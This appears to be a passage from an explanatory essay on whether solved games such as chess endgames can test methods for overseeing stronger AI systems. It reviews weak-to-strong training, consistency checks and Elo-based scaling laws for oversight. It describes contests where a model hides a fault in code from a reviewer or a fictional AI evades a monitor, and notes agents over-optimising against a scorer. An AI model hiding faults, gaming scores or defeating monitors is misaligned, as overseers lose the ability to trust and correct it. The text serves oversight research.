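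Michie doubted that more information would be enough. He noted that the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made more mistakes because alarms and printouts overwhelmed them. A complete search tree with a hundred million positions would be just as useless to a supervisor. He wanted programs to work within a "human window", using only as much memory and calculation as people can handle, even if this made them perform worse. He accepted that simpler systems could stay opaque. For example, a manager may not care how a program draws up a good work schedule.

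van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, explain the idea with queen against rook. People can understand a short program that searches the whole game, but they can't carry it out. They can look up moves in a printed table, but the moves don't make sense to them. Between these extremes are programs that divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the king to the edge. People can both understand and follow these, as with the ten goals for bishop and knight.

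Van Emden and Vellino also retell a case from industry. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators as supervisors. The operators couldn't understand what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the system was working well. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when it went wrong.

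This supports Michie's extrapolation better than the chess masters' embarrassment does. Thompson's table was always right, so a supervisor who never interfered would have made no mistakes. In a control room, the danger comes from a system that is usually right but sometimes wrong. An experimenter could recreate that danger in chess by replacing a few of the table's moves with bad ones and asking players to decide when to overrule it. If players first interfered too much and then too little, as the steelworkers did, they would be showing the same weakness in a very different task.

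Michie (1989) extended the argument to science, discussing limits on the solutions that people can grasp and using protein prediction as one example. Since then, DeepMind's AlphaFold has learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately without providing a theory of how they fold. Biologists use its predictions anyway, because they can compare them with shapes measured in the laboratory and, unlike Michie's air traffic supervisors, have time to do so.

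### What labels can measure

The objection to learning about oversight from solved games is strongest for research, where reviewers can reject a paper for a weak argument, as Viet Nguyen did with one of the agents' papers. An overseer in a deep endgame rarely gets an argument to criticise, so a low score there might mean only that the experimenters had removed what reviewers mainly rely on.

Defenders of games can reply that the experimenter needs only labels, although the overseer needs reasons. Nobody had to understand the endgame of two bishops against a knight to count Roycroft's wins. Labels can also show whether an overseer uses reasons well. Suppose one overseer accepts every move, while another judges 90 per cent of good moves and 90 per cent of bad moves correctly. If 90 per cent of the adviser's moves are good, both overseers are right 90 per cent of the time. If only half are good,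 the first overseer's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, while the second's stays at 90. The experimenter can therefore tell them apart by changing the adviser, without reading any arguments.

The table can also help to test an adviser's arguments. If the adviser claims that a move wins because it pins a bishop, the experimenter can change the position to remove the pin and look up whether the move still wins. Any one change might have other effects, so the experimenter would need to try several. The experimenter could then present the same move with a sound reason, a false reason or no reason, and measure how much each version sways the overseer. Nobody can do either as precisely with the arguments for a pension reform.

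This reply shows that an experimenter can measure overseers accurately in a game, but not that they will do equally well elsewhere. An honest adviser in a 71-move win may have no reason short enough for a person to follow, and a dishonest adviser can claim the same, so the overseer can't tell them apart. An honest scientist can usually offer data and an argument, so deep endgames are a poor model of most research today. They would be a better model of research by AI systems if those systems came to rely on arguments that people can't follow, as Bowkis and colleagues expect they may.

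### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics now provides a real case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presented in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Specialists have had almost no time to study the manuscripts, and checking even one long proof can take months.

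A proof in Lean is a certificate. If the program accepts it, a reviewer can be confident that the formal statement is true without following the argument, even if no one understands it. So overseeing research doesn't always require knowing why a result is true. When the task is to check whether a formal statement is true, the manuscripts resemble positions in an endgame table, and it hardly matters that their author may be better at mathematics than the reviewer.

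The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers, for example, makes 3 − 5 equal to 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who overlooks this may prove a correct theorem about the wrong quantity. A statement's assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. Epoch AI's caution about the need to formalise problems correctly applies here too. But statements are usually much shorter than proofs, and a reviewer can test one on simple examples.

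Mathematicians also want to know more than whether a statement is true. Dubuque complained that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, had added "merely a single bit of information" to mathematics. He contrasted it with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he valued mainly for methods that others could use elsewhere. A reviewer deciding which of 722 results deserve further work needs to know whether they contain such methods, and Lean can't check that. For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, reviewers still have to look for faulty steps themselves.

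The checked manuscripts could still supply labels for experiments on research itself. Reviewers could read a manuscript's ordinary argument without the Lean proof and decide whether to accept the result. Since every checked result is true, a reviewer who accepted everything would get a perfect score, so the experimenters would have to add false results. They could alter a statement until it is false, have Lean check a counterexample, and then ask the model for a persuasive argument in the statement's favour. The labels would be as reliable as those of an endgame table if the statements were formalised correctly, and reviewers would have real mathematical reasons to assess. But the experiment would cover only claims that someone can state in Lean, which excludes most of what a reviewer of an AI safety experiment or a draft law has to judge.

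## Oversight methods tried both in games and in other tasks

The most direct way to test whether findings from games apply to other tasks is to run the same oversight method in both and compare the results. From the game alone, someone might conclude that a figure, a trend, or a ranking of methods will hold elsewhere, or only that the method isn't generally reliable. Such conclusions can be checked against a few studies, although none of them used an endgame table.

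### Weak teachers in chess, language and chat

Burns and colleagues ran the same weak-to-strong experiment on chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and the task of predicting which chatbot answer people preferred. In each case, a large student model learned from the flawed labels of a small teacher model. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

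They scored each student by the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the accuracy of the small model, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If these are 60, 72 and 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between weak and ceiling, which gives a score of 60 per cent. A score of zero means the student did no better than the small model.

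Random errors in the test labels cancel out of the score, which helps when comparing tasks. If a tenth of the yes-or-no labels in the test are wrong at random, the three accuracies in the example appear as 58, 67.6 and 74 per cent, and the student still recovers 9.6 points of a 16-point gap, or 60 per cent. Errors that the labels share with the models don't cancel. The score also doesn't show the size of the gap, so 60 per cent could mean a gain of only 1.2 points on a two-point gap.

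| | Language questions | Chess puzzles | Preferences between chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap recovered by plain training | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | from near 0% with the weakest teachers to over 40% with teachers close to the student's size | about 10%, and almost never over 20% |
| Effect of a larger student with the same teacher | recovers more | recovers less | little or no gain |
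| Most successful addition | rewarding confidence | small steps | extra reading of chat text |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of models on all three tasks, but the figures from chess don't predict those on the other two. In chess, plain training recovered less of the gap as students outgrew their teachers, while on the language questions it recovered more. A researcher who had seen only the chess results would have predicted the wrong trend for the language questions.

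The ranking of methods also differed between chess and other tasks. In chess, the best results came from bootstrapping, in which a small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for the next. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas with plain training it had levelled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on chat preferences.

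A plausible explanation is that bootstrapping replaces one large gap between teacher and student with several small ones, so it should help most where plain training works much better across small gaps than large ones. That was true of chess but not of the other two tasks. Someone who understood this could have predicted where bootstrapping would help, but only after measuring how well plain training works on each task, which requires correct labels.

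For the language questions, Burns and colleagues got better results by rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than plain training. In their announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues said the method didn't work on chat preferences. There, they recovered another 10 to 20 per cent of the gap by first training the student on the text of the chatbot answers, without saying which ones people preferred.

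The chess in this study was also very different from a solved game, because people can solve the puzzles and the models had already seen many games by players rated 1800 or higher. So the study compares a crisp task with a fuzzier one, both within human reach.

Its results may also overstate how well models would learn from human teachers. A model trained on human writing may become very good at predicting human mistakes, and could learn to repeat them. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models, and the larger ones copied fewer of their teacher's errors. Even so, long training on weak labels did some harm. Stopping when the student's true accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 per cent more of the gap on chat preferences and 15 per cent more on language questions, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

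### Better methods, and where they stopped working

In follow-up work, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tried a range of changes to the training. Only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. None of their tasks was a game, but they tested whether methods developed on one task worked on others, which any argument from games depends on. The agents developed their methods on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, again with a teacher and a student, but now using two small open models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent within five days, for about $18,000.

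The agents could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked, so the 97 per cent partly reflects selecting whatever happened to do well on that test. Results on new tasks, in which the student had to judge whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem was correct, are better evidence. Wen and colleagues let themselves adjust each method's settings but not the method itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in code, where it recovered about twice as much as the best hand-tuned method. Another method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the student worse in code.

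That second method relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Like bootstrapping, it carried over only to a task with the feature it relied on.

Wen and colleagues also applied a method that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap with the small models to Claude Sonnet 4, using a different collection of chat preferences and Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which answer the strong model leans towards, and then trains on corrected labels. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The strong model's leanings on the new data were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they measured these leanings poorly, because they asked the model for a single-letter choice without letting it reason first.

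This is a poor result for a transfer between two tasks that look almost identical, but it comes from a single attempt. Transfer went better in Anthropic's later experiments on reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the best method its agents discovered stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger.

If the ranking of methods can change between mathematics and code, a ranking from chess is weak evidence of how they would rank in either, though it is still useful for choosing what to try next. Anthropic recommends that agents test their ideas on several kinds of task during the search, and a solved game would be easy to add.

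### Looking for contradictions

Another of the agents' methods recovered 93 per cent of the gap on chat preferences. It relied partly on rewarding the student for preferring the same answer whichever of the two came first. This test needs no correct labels, because a model whose preference changes with the order must be wrong at least once.

*Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, turns such contradictions into a general way to find mistakes. A consistency check has two parts: a relation P that holds between some questions, and a relation Q that must then hold between their true answers. In symbols,

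P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …),

where the x's are the questions and the y's are the true answers. For example, a football team can't win a tournament without surviving the group stage, so the chance that it survives must be at least as high as the chance that it wins. If a model puts these chances at 40 and 50 per cent, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

In chess, such relations follow from the rules. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions with eight pieces each and had Leela Chess Zero evaluate each position in several orientations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). For about 1,200 positions (0.6 per cent), the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 between orientations.

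Another check uses the fact that playing the best move shouldn't change a position's value. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because White could force mate. Searching eight times as much per move cut the failure rate by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

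The researchers then applied the same idea to forecasting. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions about future events, in 1,220 versions altogether. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Check | Rule for the true answers | GPT-4's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | the chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% |
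| Time | a record for the 100 metres can't get slower | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% |

The last figure looks much worse than the others partly because of how the researchers counted failures. A pair of answers failed the negation check if the two probabilities added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100 per cent. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides before comparing it with 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to fail. For example, if a model says that P(A) is 0.5, P(B given A) is 0.4, P(B) is 0.3 and P(A given B) is 0.5, the two products are 0.2 and 0.15. The model fails, even though all four answers may be only slightly off. Failure rates from different checks therefore can't be compared directly even within forecasting, let alone between forecasting and chess.

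The third application was to law, where courts often disagree about the right decision. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again about the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. People can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct decision in any of these cases. In another test, an older model predicted whether cases involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it gave the most weight, it changed half of its findings of no violation.

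The form of the method carried over from chess. In all three fields, researchers found errors without knowing any correct answers. Searching deliberately for failures also worked both in chess and outside it. Leela produced up to nine times as many large contradictions on boards designed to cause them as on random boards, and the human-rights model was far less consistent about the fact that most influenced its output than about a randomly chosen fact.

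The researchers had to devise new checks for each task, since rotating a board can't be used to check decisions about bail. The new checks were also less certain than the chess ones, because a rotated chess position is exactly equivalent to the original, while a reworded question may have a slightly different meaning. The researchers had to read the rewordings and discard the bad ones.

Even in chess, the pattern of failures depended on the program. Leela's evaluations were most consistent when the researchers swapped the two sides' positions, differing by more than 0.25 in only 0.01 per cent of cases. For a version of Stockfish adjusted to play about as well, the figure was 4.7 per cent, and its evaluations were more consistent when the board was rotated than when the sides were swapped. Stockfish's evaluations tend towards the extremes, which inflates its differences, so the two rates aren't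 strictly comparable. Still, one engine's results are a poor guide to which contradictions are most common in another, and a much worse guide for a language model.

Of the four kinds of conclusion, consistency checks support the one that needs the fewest assumptions. The chess results show that a system can play better than any human and still judge some positions unreliably. The bail cases show, independently of the chess results, that GPT-3.5 also judges some cases unreliably.

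But passing the checks shows very little, because a program that called every chess position a draw would never contradict itself. Training a model to pass may not help much either. When the researchers had GPT-4 consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, its failures on the negation check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but it did slightly worse on reworded questions and no better on Bayes' rule.

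Researchers could use solved games to measure how many mistakes consistency checks miss. The boards they rotated had eight pieces, one more than the complete tables cover, but the same experiment would work with six. They could then look up the true values and count all of Leela's mistakes. If Leela misjudged 1,000 positions and gave inconsistent values for 50 of them, the check would have found one mistake in twenty. That share would be different for forecasts, but it would give people some idea of how little to conclude when a check finds no inconsistencies.

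Policy advice poses a further problem, because a forecast can change the event it describes. If a respected adviser predicts that a bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and bring it down. If the adviser predicts that the bank is safe, it may survive. Either forecast could come true because it was made, and the method as it stands doesn't allow for that.

### Ratings for overseers

The studies so far compare success rates across tasks without a common measure of how far the overseen model is ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to supply one. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and they rate the players by Elo. Each model has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. In each contest it also has two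 domain ratings, one for its skill as overseer and one for its skill on the other side. The chance that the overseer succeeds is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400)),

where O is the overseer's domain rating and S is the stronger model's.

They expected a model's domain rating to stay flat until its general ability reached the minimum needed to play at all. Above that minimum, they expected the rating to rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model played as well as the game allows.

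One test of this used a solved game closely related to the counter game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves totals of 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Language models of varying ability wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected curve, levelling off once the models found this strategy.

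Engels and colleagues then studied four contests that involve oversight. The first was the party game Mafia, in which villagers must find out which player is secretly working against them. The second was a debate on questions with known answers. In the third, one model hid a fault in a program and another reviewed the program. The last was a simulated story in which a monitor tries to keep a fictional AI system under control and a third language model decides what happens.

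| Contest | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | the overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | the overseer | 51.7% |
| Hidden fault in code | the stronger model | 10.0% |
| Simulated story | the overseer | 9.4% |

The general gap is the same in every row, so the differences come from how much general ability helps in each contest and how large an advantage one side has at the start. For example, an overseer might lead an opponent of equal general ability by 200 domain points. If the opponent instead has 400 more general points, each worth a quarter of a domain point, it gains 100 domain points. The overseer still leads by 100 and succeeds 64 per cent of the time. If each general point is worth one and a half domain points, the opponent gains 600 and leads by 400, and the overseer succeeds 9 per cent of the time. In the simulated story,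 stronger models gained almost nothing from their general ability, so the overseer must have started far behind.

A ranking of the four contests by these figures would mostly reflect their rules. Debate's estimate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than the others, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In Mafia, by contrast, a villager who votes at random will almost always lose.

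The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the overseer leads by 400 domain points at equal general ability, and both sides gain one domain point for each general point, a single step across a general gap of 400 points succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four equal steps, the overall success rate falls to 52 per cent.

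The estimated best number of steps varied between the contests. It rose with the gap in Mafia, debate and the simulated story, but in code review it was two for gaps of a certain size and one for larger gaps. Someone who had studied only Mafia would have recommended too many steps for reviewing the code of a much stronger model. Bootstrapping, which also works in small steps, similarly helped in chess but hardly anywhere else.

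In all four contests, the estimated chance of successful oversight generally fell as the stronger model's advantage over the overseer grew. But greater general ability helped overseers a lot in some contests and very little in code review. In debate, it helped judges on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated all these percentages from fitted lines. They assumed that the lines continue without levelling off, although in the solved game they did level off. They also assumed that the steps are independent, so a weakness shared by all the overseers would make the true figures worse. The models played hostile roles only because a prompt told them to, and most are now badly out of date. The percentages are best read as evidence that success depends heavily on the task, not as estimates of a new system's risk.

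### How close the other tasks came

None of these studies included a task that was both open-ended and beyond human skill, the kind for which an argument from games is most useful.

| Task | What stood in for the correct answer | Open-ended? | Beyond human skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess positions judged by Leela | rules about equivalent positions | no | yes |
| Chess puzzles | published solutions | no | no |
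| Preferences between chatbot answers | people's choices | partly | no |
| Forecasts | rules of probability and common sense | no | the models were probably worse than people |
| Bail decisions | a rule about worse criminal records | partly | no |
| Finding a hidden fault in code | a record of the fault | no | no |
| Simulated story | another language model's verdict | yes | no |

The researchers had little choice about this, because their scores depend on correct answers or a known winner. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers who train a system on easier tasks have to predict how it will behave on the hardest fuzzy tasks, because they can't measure its behavior on those tasks.

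Wen and colleagues' agents did original research, and did it better than the people who had tried, but they had a score to improve, which made the task crisp. Anthropic says that it chose the problem for this reason and that most problems in alignment research are much less tidy. Bowkis and colleagues say that agents might, at a later stage, do work such as inventing weak-to-strong generalization and a way to measure it, the performance gap recovered. If an agent proposed a new measure of this kind, someone would need to judge whether it captured anything important, and a high score on the old measure would not show that it did.

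Consistency checking is the only one of these methods that researchers could apply to such work without first finding the answers. A reviewer could ask an AI system to assess the same safety experiment twice, with the results described in a different order, or ask whether a policy would still be advisable if its costs were higher. A contradiction would be a good reason to distrust the system's answers. But if the system gave the same wrong answer every time, the check would miss the error.
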